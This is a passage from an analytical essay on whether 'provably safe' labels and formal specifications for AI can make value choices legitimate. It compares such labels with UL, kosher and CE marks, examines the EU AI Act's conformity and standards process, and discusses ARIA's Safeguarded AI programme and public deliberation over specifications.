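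One is inspection by UL's staff, who visit factories unannounced to confirm that the goods match the sample that passed the tests. This is not foolproof. In 1980 the new owner of Federal Pacific Electric disclosed that the firm had obtained UL's approval for circuit breakers by deceptive testing. Still, deceiving UL takes some trouble, whereas GAO's investigators only had to fill in forms.

UL also has rivals. American workplace-safety rules accept marks from several government-recognised laboratories, which test against published standards. A manufacturer who finds UL slow or expensive can use another laboratory but must meet the same requirements, so it is harder for laboratories to win customers by asking for less. A laboratory may also be sued for carelessness. In 1967 a federal court in Delaware held that workers injured by an exploding fire extinguisher could sue UL for negligence in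 approving it.

Most householders have never read a UL standard, but they benefit from the UL mark because electricians, building inspectors and insurers know roughly what it requires and can refuse equipment without it. Premise 1 is harmless here because these experts look out for householders.

*Kosher* (2013), by the law professor Timothy Lytton, describes widespread fraud in American kosher certification in the early twentieth century, when supervisors often depended on the butchers they supervised and laws against fraud did little to help. The large agencies that grew up later pay their own inspectors. They also have reason to watch one another, since a biscuit that one agency certifies may contain an emulsifier that another has approved. If the second agency is careless, the first may put its symbol on a biscuit that isn't kosher.

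Only a small minority of the people who buy kosher food keep strictly to the dietary laws, but they know the rules well and complain when they find a mistake, which also benefits more casual buyers. Rabbis disagree about how strict some rules should be, so there are many certification symbols, and observant buyers learn which ones their community accepts. Estlund's point that a doctor's authority comes from the patient's consent applies here, since the buyers choose the authority and eat the food themselves.

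### Which of these conditions a proof-based label meets

A proof provides a more accurate check than any of these marks. Anyone with a proof checker can repeat the check, so a certifier who skipped 1,000 reviews, as the FTC alleged of TRUSTe, would be easy to catch. Copies of a program are also identical, so certifiers don't need to visit a factory to confirm that later units match the one tested.

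But a proof is only as reliable as its world model. If a world model wrongly assumed that a petrol-powered alarm clock used almost no fuel, someone could prove that the clock met the Energy Star margin, and a reader would find no error in the proof. A proof about the taxis would be unreliable in the same way if their brakes were worse than the model assumes. A proof-based label therefore still needs people to measure brakes and tyres on cars in service, with unannounced checks if the company has a reason to hide the results.

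Rival verifiers would be easy to set up, because checking a proof takes little effort. But competition among them might help less than it did with electrical goods, where the laboratories share published standards. If companies can write their own specifications, they don't need a lenient verifier. A company whose taxis cannot meet a demanding specification can prove that they meet a weak one and advertise them as "provably safe", just as a more careful competitor does. It also has more to gain from doing this than the careful competitor, so adverse selection could return without anyone cheating.

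It is unclear who would be liable if a certified system injured someone. The firm that held a licence for the VIPER chip's software dropped its case before a court could decide what the claim of proof meant. A verifier that had correctly certified a taxi could tell an injured cyclist that the proof was sound and someone else chose the specification. Courts have sometimes held those who write standards responsible. In 1996 New Jersey's highest court upheld a verdict against the American Association of Blood Banks, after a patient caught HIV from a transfusion in 1984. The association had not recommended an indirect screening test for donors, partly because the test would have cost money, excluded healthy donors and had an uncertain benefit. The jury could hold the association responsible for a value choice, though only after the harm was done. Victims of an AI system might win a similar case,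 but they would have to persuade a jury that a specification was unreasonable when the company could point to a mathematical proof.

The biggest difference between these marks and a "provably safe" label may be how many users know the standard. Koopman and a few other specialists read driving specifications closely, but far more electricians and observant shoppers deal with UL and kosher marks every day. A shopper can also choose another kosher symbol, while the people in the car ahead can't choose a more cautious taxi to drive behind them.

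The standards behind the successful marks were also less contested than the values in an AI specification. Almost everyone agrees that a lamp shouldn't give electric shocks, and people who keep kosher had agreed on most of the rules long before certification agencies existed. The Energy Star margin is a value choice, but a refrigerator buyer who would prefer a different margin loses only a few dollars a year. By contrast, the choice between 42 and 83 metres trades some people's time against other people's safety.

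The American organic standard is an exception, because people fought over it. When the US Department of Agriculture published a draft in December 1997 that left room for irradiation, genetic engineering and sewage sludge as fertiliser, it received more than 275,000 comments, most of them hostile, and the final rule excluded all three. Shoppers could object before the national mark existed because the department had to publish its draft and invite comments. A company that writes its own specification and proves that its system meets it usually has no such duty.

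## CE marking and the EU AI Act

A company that sells toys, lifts or heart valves in the European Union has less freedom over its specification because EU law sets what the product must achieve. The maker must mark the product with the letters CE to declare that it complies. Energy Star is voluntary, but a product that needs the CE mark may not be sold without it. From December 2027 the same rule will cover many AI systems.

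### What the letters CE declare

Since 1985 the EU has mostly limited its product-safety laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. For example, the law on toys requires that small parts not choke a young child, and a standard specifies how hard a tester must pull on a teddy bear's eye. The maker collects drawings and test results in a file, signs a declaration of conformity and prints the CE mark.

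Only some products need a check by someone other than the manufacturer. A toy maker can do the whole assessment itself if it follows standards that cover all the toy's hazards. Riskier products, such as implants, need assessment by a *notified body*, an organisation that a national government has approved for this work. Its four-digit number then appears beside the CE mark. Shoppers who don't know about the number cannot tell whether an outside organisation was involved.

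Officials doubt that buyers understand the CE mark. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Unravel the system behind CE marking* (2017) warned that consumers cannot assume that a toy car or bicycle helmet with the mark is safe. It reported that about 800 marked products a year have to leave the European market because they are unsafe or unhealthy. That figure counts only detected products, so it doesn't show how common unsafe ones are. Poland's consumer office, UOKiK, tells shoppers in *Information for consumers* that, contrary to what many people think, the mark is neither a safety certificate nor proof of quality.

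Surveys of buyers are scarce. NSAI, Ireland's standards authority, showed 984 people the real mark next to a fake one, and 49 per cent did not recognise the real one, about the same result as guessing would give. European Commission (2008) staff considering a new safety mark noted that shoppers look for brands more than marks, and that price matters most.

None of this measures what people believe the mark means, which is the subject of premise 2. If few shoppers notice the mark, it cannot mislead many of them. It probably matters more to customs officers, shops and hospitals, who need to know whether they may accept a product.

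### The PIP breast implants

In 2008 Elisabeth Schmitt, a patient in Germany, received CE-marked breast implants from the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). In 2010 French authorities established that PIP had used industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards, according to Scottish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*. Schmitt had the implants removed, and PIP became insolvent. Thousands of other women had received PIP implants.

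PIP's notified body was the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland. It assessed PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking implants, and reviewed the implant's design on paper, which specified an approved medical gel. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited the factory eight times and announced every visit. It never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants.

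Schmitt sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. According to the London barristers' chambers Brick Court, she argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company was not using approved silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the law on medical devices required of a notified body.

In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look through a manufacturer's records. But once a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all steps necessary to meet its obligations. Bristows' *Case analysis Elisabeth Schmitt v TUV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* adds that the court allowed notified bodies some discretion as long as they acted with due diligence. The court left it to national law to decide when a patient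 could claim damages.

National courts have since disagreed with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier rulings. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In February 2020, it accepted in a health insurer's case that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients under German law, and sent the case back for a new hearing. *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, in the National Law Review, reports that a French court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, France's highest civil court reopened the matter in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal upheld a finding of negligence in 2021. The EU court ruled in 2020 that EU law did not prevent PIP's insurer from limiting its cover to harm in France.

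The European Commission also recommended unannounced audits and noted that there was no established practice for them. A 2017 regulation then required notified bodies to audit medical-device makers without notice at least once every five years.

In both the PIP fraud and the case of VIPER, the chip whose makers advertised an unfinished proof, the public claim went further than the checks. Nobody in the PIP case defended industrial silicone as a reasonable filling. But how often to inspect without warning is a value choice, because more inspections raise the price of every implant and fewer expose patients to more risk. Before the reforms, the law largely left this choice to a company that the manufacturer paid.

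### How an AI system gets the mark

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies the same method to AI. Hiring is one of the uses that the Act regulates closely, so software that screens job applicants, like the games sold by pymetrics, can illustrate the steps.

The first step is to establish whether the system is *high-risk*. One group of high-risk systems consists of those for uses that the Act lists: biometrics (such as face recognition), critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts. The other group consists mainly of AI that serves as a safety component in a product already subject to EU safety law, such as a medical device. The *provider*, the company that puts the system on the market, has some influence here. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, a system has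 a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software intended only for convenience or efficiency does not. (Automated taxis are outside this scheme, because EU law has a separate approval system for cars.)

Next, the provider has to meet the Act's requirements, which cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Much of the wording is open to interpretation, such as the requirements that any remaining risk be "acceptable" and that accuracy be "appropriate". Providers must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. These requirements don't determine whether hiring software is acceptable if Black applicants pass at 85 per cent of the rate of White applicants.

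Standards are meant to fill such gaps. A *harmonised standard* is one that a recognised European standards body has drafted at the Commission's request. It acquires legal force once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Systems that conform to the standard "shall be presumed" to meet the Act's requirements, to the extent that the standard covers them (Article 40, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Lawyers call this the *presumption of conformity*. Providers may ignore the standard, but then they have to show in some other way that they meet the law. An authority can still act against a system that follows the standard, but it must first overcome the presumption.

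Under premise 2, people take conformance as evidence that a system is safe or fair, and the presumption makes that inference a legal rule. In the earlier formula for a listener's confidence, c × q, c is the probability that the system conforms and q is the probability that a conforming system is good enough. For whatever the standard covers, the law in effect sets q at 1 until someone shows otherwise.

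### Who checks the provider

The provider then has to have the system assessed, or assess it alone. The route depends on the kind of system:

| High-risk system | Who assesses conformity |
|---|---|
| Employment, education, credit, policing, migration, courts, infrastructure | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has applied harmonised standards in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
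| Biometrics, if standards are missing or the provider has applied them only in part | A notified body, or a public authority if the police or immigration services will use the system |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |

The hiring company would therefore assess itself, even if no harmonised standard existed. Under the procedure, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, checks its own technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that it designed and developed the system as documented.

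A biometrics company that applies a standard doesn't need outside assessment, so the content of the standard matters more. The 2026 amendment made clear that adding a high-risk AI component to a product doesn't by itself require the manufacturer to get a third-party assessment.

One reason to allow self-assessment is that notified bodies might not have the staff to check every recruitment tool in Europe. Another is that outside checks cost small companies proportionally more. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, reports a similar concern that compulsory certification before release could favour established firms. The Commission can still require checks by notified bodies for the other listed uses if self-assessment proves ineffective.

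Finally, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark, which may be digital if the product is only software. A substantial change requires a new assessment. But if a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. A vendor might plan for its software to become stricter or more lenient as it learns which recruits stay in their jobs, and keep the mark throughout.

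Almost none of this is compulsory yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The regulation gives the late arrival of standards as one reason for the delay.

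### The first finished standard

CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, are writing the harmonised standards for the Act through a joint committee, JTC 21. The committee's first is EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 12 July 2026 as the date it was adopted and 14 October as the date it took effect as a harmonised standard.

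EN 18286 gives companies a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything". It should make companies more careful, but a company can have a quality management system and still use almost any hiring rule, just as the breast implant maker PIP had procedures and still used the wrong silicone.

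Most of the standards that bear directly on value choices are unfinished. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July fact sheet from Luxembourg's standards office, lists drafts on risk management, human oversight, datasets and bias among 35 projects in development. The committee drafting them had already published 18 documents, including one on the competence of professional AI ethicists. Drafts on risk management, logging and cybersecurity went out for comment in May. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the logging standard's publication date, six months before the first duties apply, and the Commission must then review it.

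The delay has also affected how people can object. Draft standards normally go to the national members and interested parties for comment, and then to a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a shortcut for AI standards, in which CEN and CENELEC skip the vote if the first stage has a positive outcome, and deal with the comments in the next version of the standard. A harmonised standard could therefore include a weakness in its rules on bias that a trade union had already pointed out. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and say it answers an urgent demand for standards.

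### Value choices in a technical committee

While the Act was still a proposal, Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the real rule-making would probably happen in the standards bodies. They pointed out that the European Parliament has no binding veto over harmonised standards, and consumer groups and other affected people find it hard to take part in writing them. A committee of engineers might know a great deal about measuring bias, but Estlund's account of the expert/boss fallacy suggests that this doesn't entitle it to decide how much bias applicants must put up with.

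In *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt describe three ways standards bodies could handle hard questions about fairness. The bodies could answer the questions themselves, but their technical discussions tend to exclude the public. Or they could write down whatever people already agree on. Laux and colleagues found that one major standards body had usually done this, and warned that it would create a false sense of safety and leave the hard questions to developers. They prefer the third option, standards that make companies test their systems and publish the results, so that people with a better claim to decide can do so locally. For the hiring software, that might mean showing an employer and its works council each group's pass rate before they buy.

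The committee's membership is also disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that the technology industry dominates the work, and that companies are "writing rules that will govern their own AI products" behind closed doors. The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission cited a questionnaire from the committee's own task group, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

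The two accounts are hard to compare because outsiders cannot see the list of participants and their employers. The Commission holds no official statistics, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The questionnaire also groups "independents" with civil society, although an independent consultant may have AI companies as clients. The Commission objects that the strict conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would shut out AI companies and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. This is a fair reason to let the companies take part, but a weaker reason to keep participants' names secret.

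In her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that harmonised standards are part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights. The EU court ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to the finished standards, but it did not decide whether this extends to minutes and lists of participants. The Commission thinks it does not. On 27 November, Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

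### How good the replies are

The Commission's case rests partly on consultation. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, the only stage open to everyone. Four organisations, representing small businesses, consumers, the environment and trade unions, follow the committee's work with EU funding. The consumer group, ANEC, receives an average of €1.37 million a year for all its work on standards, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says ANEC's experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The trade unions' confederation chairs a task group on inclusiveness. These groups have a real opportunity to influence the text, but only the national standards bodies vote, and the Commission acknowledges that long procedures, costs and lack of skills still hold the groups back. The shortcut also weakens the public enquiry.

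The Commission's review is another safeguard. Its officials attend the committee's meetings, and in February 2025 about a dozen of them examined all the drafts and found several problems. The Commission also refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management, because it treats risk in a fundamentally different way from the Act. The standard is mainly about risks to the organisation that uses it, whereas the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. The refusal is good evidence that the review can catch a value choice that conflicts with the law.

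The review is much less useful where the law leaves the choice open. In its reply, the Commission accepts that it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. If the Act allows both an 80 and a 95 per cent threshold for the hiring software, neither would fail the review. Member states and the Parliament can object formally after publication, but the Commission decides the outcome. It can also write its own rules, called common specifications, if standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". In February it was not planning to do so, although it might reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

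Another defence is that the committee need not choose thresholds, because a standard can prescribe a process and leave thresholds to others. EN 18286 is largely a process standard. Suppose the standard on bias required providers to measure the gap between groups, record it and justify the level they accept. One vendor could accept a ratio of 80 per cent and another could insist on 95, and both could affix the CE mark. The committee would have avoided making an illegitimate decision by leaving it to companies that assess themselves.

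The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards calls for requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices and tests that can show compliance objectively. A standard on bias could meet both conditions by setting a numerical threshold, but then the committee would be making the value choice. Requiring vendors to publish their bias figures, as Laux and colleagues suggest, seems better, since a test can show objectively whether a published figure is correct. Somebody with the authority and the time would still need to decide whether the figure is acceptable.

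Harmonised standards still have a better claim to legitimacy than a specification a company writes alone. Elected legislators passed the Act, a public institution requested the standards and reviews them, and at least some affected groups take part in the committee's meetings. Premise 4 is therefore weaker here than for the taxi company. How much weaker depends on whether the committee publishes its membership and answers objections before a standard takes effect.

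### Whether a proof would change this

A formal proof would change very little under EN 18286, because the standard concerns how a company works, not what its software does. For example, a proof that software keeps the gap between groups below a limit does not show that managers reviewed complaints properly.

A proof against the company's own specification would have no special legal effect. The presumption of conformity comes from following harmonised standards or common specifications, so a face-recognition company that proved conformance to a document it had written would still need a notified body. This stops a company from gaining credit by picking an easy specification, as it could with a "provably safe" label. The protection depends on the quality of the standard, and it fails if the standard lets the company choose the threshold.

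Proofs would help most where a standard contains definite requirements for the software itself. If the logging standard required every decision to leave a record, a provider could prove that no run of the program skips one, and an inspector could confirm this without relying on the provider's self-assessment. A commitment like the one in FairProof, a digital seal that fixes a model without revealing it, would also let an inspector detect a company that proved one model and sold another, the software equivalent of PIP's substitution. But a proof about an implant's design would not have revealed what was in the barrels at the factory, and a proof about hiring software would likewise depend on honest data about real applicants.

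In the formula, a proof would raise c almost to 1, while the law already treats q as 1. An authority that thought an 80 per cent threshold unfair could no longer expect to find that the software missed it, so it would have to argue that the threshold itself falls short of the Act. If the standard had set the threshold, the authority would have to overcome the presumption of conformity and perhaps file a formal objection through a member state. If the vendor had chosen it, the authority could ask the vendor to justify it, but only if someone noticed that the CE mark and the word "proved" depended on that choice.

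## Whether a written specification exposes value choices or shields them

An authority can challenge an 80 per cent threshold only if somebody notices that a person chose it. Supporters of formal specifications think people are much more likely to notice this when a company has to write the threshold down than when it results from how the company trained its software. If they are right, formal methods could expose many value choices.

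### The case for writing it down

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that their approach "makes democratic oversight easier", because regulators and other outsiders can audit and discuss a concrete specification. They point to other safety-critical industries, where a developer has to state every assumption behind the claim that a system meets society's limits on risk. The regulator or the public can then reject an assumption, which they cannot do when a company builds and evaluates an AI system by methods that it keeps secret or that outsiders cannot follow.

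Suppose a rival firm sells taxis that run on a neural network trained on recordings of human drivers. These taxis also keep some distance from the car ahead, but the distance isn't written down anywhere and may vary with the weather or the shape of the other car. A parent who thinks it too short would have to measure it on the road, and the firm could answer that its taxis drive as people do. The company that proved its taxis keep 42 metres had to choose a braking figure of 6 m/s², so a critic can ask why it isn't 4.

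The proof matters as well as the document. A critic who gets a company to reword one of its published principles may not change the product at all. But a company that has to prove conformance can adopt a stricter rule only if its system meets it. People who argue about the number are therefore arguing about what the taxis will do, to the extent that the world model is accurate.

Rediet Abebe, Solon Barocas and colleagues argued in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020) that computing requires people to state their goals and inputs explicitly, which gives others a chance to contest choices that would otherwise stay implicit. They also warned that formalising a problem can draw attention towards whatever is easiest to formalise. In the same year the economist Diane Coyle and the computer scientist Adrian Weller argued in *"Explaining" Machine Learning Reveals Policy Challenges* that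 policymakers often leave their objectives vague, which helps people who disagree to support the same policy. A machine-learning system needs a definite objective, so using one exposes the disagreement. For example, a bylaw that tells taxis to drive "with reasonable care" can satisfy both parents and commuters until someone has to replace the phrase with a number. Having to choose a number makes the decision harder, but it also lets both sides see that there is a decision to make.

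Parties that distrust each other may be the closest readers of a formal specification. Dalrymple and colleagues note that some nuclear treaties succeeded largely because each side could verify what the other was doing. A proof certificate could allow similar verification for AI, since a rival company or country could run the checker itself, and it would have a strong reason to read the specification first.

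There is some evidence that publishing a threshold attracts criticism. Users of US census data argued over the epsilon that the Census Bureau published, but when the Bureau relied on swapping, it published no rate for them to dispute. AI companies have also published thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, that trigger extra precautions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares them and concludes that the companies set them ad hoc and "with limited justification". The thresholds also differ in the kinds of risk they address. Outsiders could not have made this comparison if the companies had kept the documents private. However, the documents are mostly ordinary prose without proofs, so the comparison shows a benefit of publication rather than of formal methods.

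### What the technique can deliver

If nobody can prove much about an AI system, its specification may have little to do with what it does. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, complains in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that many papers "substantially over-claim". Even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating them as exact real numbers would simplify the proof, but computers round them, so the conclusions would not apply to the model as it actually runs. He argues that even with a proof relative to a world model, somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time listing what could go wrong and why they expect that it would or wouldn't.

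Other critics add that a proof describes a design, and customers cannot easily tell whether the machine they are using matches it, especially with a chatbot, where they cannot see the machine. A digital seal like FairProof's would partly address this problem, at least for models small enough for such methods.

Supporters reply that engineers needn't verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones with verification in mind and have untrusted AI supply the proofs. In 2024 some of them expected AI to prove theorems as well as someone with a PhD by 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis went well beyond that. But the critics had mostly accepted that AI would help with proofs, and doubted that it would help as much with world models and specifications. They still have a point about specifications. *The Missing Layer* (2026) argues that translating what people want into something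 a machine can check is not yet a recognisable engineering discipline.

These limits weaken the case that specifications expose value choices in two ways. A company may publish a specification for the one property it can prove, and public debate may then focus on that property. The town could spend a year debating the gap between cars on the motorway and never discuss how the taxis treat cyclists. Some specifications are also unreadable in the part that contains the value choices. One type on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale uses logic at the top level but relies on neural networks to recognise human concepts. Its published text might consist of "never cause harm" and several million numbers that determine what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with specifications learned from human feedback, because people usually cannot interpret them.

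### Public texts that hide a choice

A readable text can also make a political choice look neutral. In *Algorithmic Realism* (2020), Ben Green and Salomé Viljoen compare computer scientists' reliance on formal methods with legal formalism, an influential style of reasoning in American courts around 1900 in which judges presented their rulings as deductions from general principles. In 1905, the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours on the principle of freedom of contract, as if a baker and an employer bargained on equal terms. Anyone could read the ruling, but its deductive tone still helped make a contested view of the economy look like law. But the legal realists were able to expose the politics in such rulings partly because the reasoning was in print.

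In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argue that no group of experts, least of all technologists alone, should decide which risks count and which values a safe AI should have. Publishing a specification doesn't answer this objection if engineers still write it. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz similarly argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that mathematics alone cannot remove the vagueness of "safe", and that developers need to give the people affected a way to respond.

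The comparison with other industries may also make AI look better than it should. In nuclear energy, a regulator can compare a developer's figures with existing risk limits. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), society has not agreed on such limits for AI, so technologists can apply the vocabulary of verification to thresholds that are speculative or impossible to check, and display only "a veneer of safety". If so, a formal specification would make oversight easier only once there are accepted limits and someone to enforce them.

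### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has funded research on this gap through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple initially directed. In its 2024 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA offered £3.4 million, about 6 per cent of the total, for work on how the technology should fit into society, including processes through which diverse groups could deliberate about specifications and acceptable risk.

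The call's example of a *societal risk curve* shows what such a group might discuss. The curve plots how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. With F(N) for the yearly number of accidents that kill at least N people, a regulator might require, for every N,

F(N) ≤ C/Nᵃ,

where C sets the overall level of risk and a sets how much worse a large accident is than several small ones. Suppose C is 1. One system kills a single person every year, and another kills 100 people at once every century, so both kill one person a year on average. If a is 1, both satisfy the rule. If a is 2, the limit for accidents that kill 100 people falls to one in 10,000 years, and the second system fails. People can say which system they would rather live with, and how strongly, without seeing the formula. Here the formal version helps, because it turns a vague concern about disasters into a question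 that ordinary people can answer.

ARIA chose six teams, which it lists on the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. One, under Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation, works on deliberation over specifications. Markus Brill's team, at the University of Warwick when ARIA funded it, studies how to combine people's safety preferences. Brill is also a co-author of Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, who ask which options a society should count as acceptable when its members disagree. Each person ranks the options and marks those they could accept. The simplest rule keeps every option that enough people accept, but it can let a majority override a minority with strong objections. Their alternative lets a group of s people out of n block an option if none of them accepts it and

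b > 1 − s/n,

where b is the share of all the options that every member of the group prefers to it.

Suppose 100 residents consider following distances of 42, 55, 65, 75 and 83 metres. Seventy accept all five. The other thirty accept only the longest two and always prefer a longer gap. Under majority rule, 42 metres passes with 70 per cent support. Under the veto rule, the thirty prefer four of the five options to 42 metres, so b is 0.8. This exceeds 0.7, so they can block it. They can't block 55 metres, because b is then only 0.6.

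The result depends on who draws up the list of options. If the company adds 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 metres, the thirty prefer only four options out of ten to 42 metres. Their veto now covers only 20 and 25 metres, so 42 metres survives. Dong and colleagues favour a refined version in which a minority's power also depends on how many people accept the option it wants to block. That wouldn't obviously remove the advantage of writing the list. Their experiments use existing data on elections, moral decisions and the ethics of AI, so it is unclear how well such rules work when residents set a figure that engineers must then prove is met.

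In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA announced that frontier AI was advancing too fast for the programme's original plan. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives the details in the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI to building tools for formal modelling and proof. It had also hoped for an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers", systems that check its behaviour against a specification, but came to think this was less likely to happen in time.

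ARIA also dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems. According to a later version of its *Safeguarded AI* web page, it is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. This probably leaves fewer chances to test the work on deliberation, at least for now. Almost everyone agrees that attackers shouldn't be able to take over a phone, so many security specifications contain little for the public to dispute. A power grid would be a better test, because keeping more plants in reserve prevents blackouts but raises bills.

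Legitimacy remains one of the programme's stated aims. Ammann asks how to ensure that the choices in specifications are "legitimate with respect to the stakeholders they affect", and would count it a success if specifications came close to what the people affected would endorse on reflection. The 2024 call promised a second phase, with £1 million for evaluating effects on society and a call for proposals around late 2026. The 2026 thesis describes the part of the programme that includes this work as fully funded and does not mention the second phase. The programme ends in late 2027.

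### From publication to accountability

Even a clear specification doesn't by itself make anyone accountable for it. To get the 42-metre figure changed, a resident has to obtain the document, understand it, have a recognised right to object, and reach someone with the power to change it.

A company might publish its specification but keep its world model secret, so readers would see "42 metres" without learning that it depends on good brakes. But publishing everything can be dangerous. The specification for a machine that refuses to synthesise certain pathogens would have to identify them, which would show an attacker what it left out. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, suggest publishing the criteria for an evaluation and withholding sensitive tests and private data. That seems a fair compromise, though the public would then depend on the few people who can see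 the rest.

Someone who can do the arithmetic in the RSS formula still needs some knowledge of roads to see who would gain or lose from a different braking figure.

A person who understands the document may still have no standing to object. Konrad and colleagues give the example of New York City's rules on hiring software. An employer can use such software only after a recent bias audit, and must publish a summary and notify candidates. A rejected applicant can read the summary but has no meaningful way to appeal, and no set audit result automatically suspends the software. In their illustrative scoring of five fields, automated vehicles score well on monitoring because American companies must report certain crashes, but poorly on contestability because pedestrians and others outside the vehicle have few ways to object.

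Credit decisions are easier to contest. American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse an application, so an applicant can dispute a reason, such as a debt wrongly recorded as unpaid, without knowing anything about the model. This only works where there is an individual decision to dispute, and the driver in front of a taxi gets no explanation of why it is following so closely.

Power is often the missing part. Critics can read the AI companies' thresholds and call them arbitrary, but where no law fixes a threshold, the company that wrote it decides whether to change it. Konrad and colleagues propose treating such gaps as decisive. They give a product a 1 or a 0 for each of six features, which are a defined area of use, a way to check outputs, monitoring, a responsible party, a means of appeal and a procedure for withdrawal. Its overall score is

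V = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆),

so a single 0 blocks authorisation. A flawless proof would earn the taxis a 1 for checking and couldn't make up for the lack of an appeal. The rule prevents a company from hiding a weakness behind an average. It also treats a token complaints form and an independent tribunal alike if both earn a 1, and someone has to decide what earns one.

### AI tools for reading and attacking specifications

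AI could help most with understanding specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to suggest specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates lead to different behaviour. Ammann has in mind similar tools that would show people hidden assumptions and awkward cases. According to the thesis, as AI takes over proving, trust will depend on specifications and assumptions, which people will need to audit carefully.

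A resident could give such a tool the 42-metre and 83-metre versions and ask for a situation where they lead to different outcomes. The tool might describe a taxi with overheated brakes behind a car that stops hard, where the taxi hits the car under one version and stops just in time under the other. As with a proof, the example may be hard to find but is easy to check. An engineer can do it in minutes, so the resident doesn't have to trust the tool.

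Summaries are harder to check. A tool might explain the rest of the specification accurately but leave out the assumption about brakes, and a reader who hasn't seen the document wouldn't notice. A company that supplies the tool also has a reason to make the summary reassuring. Residents could use a tool from another supplier to look for omissions, though two tools with similar training might overlook the same thing.

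In an invented example with 50,000 residents, 1,000 open the specification and 20 work out what the braking figure implies. A good AI tool raises the 20 to 600. If the licensing rules let only the company appeal against the council's decision, residents still cannot formally object. The 600 could write to the newspaper or vote the council out, which may be enough in a small town, but probably not if a national regulator or a standards committee sets the figure.

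AI could also create a new bottleneck. If 600 residents each submit 30 polished pages, the council has 18,000 pages to read and may use AI to summarise them. Software would then sit between the residents and the people who decide. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation well. It would be safer to use AI to help people find and explain objections, and to have elected or appointed people read at least the main ones and answer for the decision.

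### What a label could add

Most people will see the label and never reach the specification, so some of the repair has to happen there. A fuller label for the taxis might contain these lines:

| Addition | Example |
|---|---|
| Specification and version | Following-distance rule, version 3: at least 42 metres at 108 km/h |
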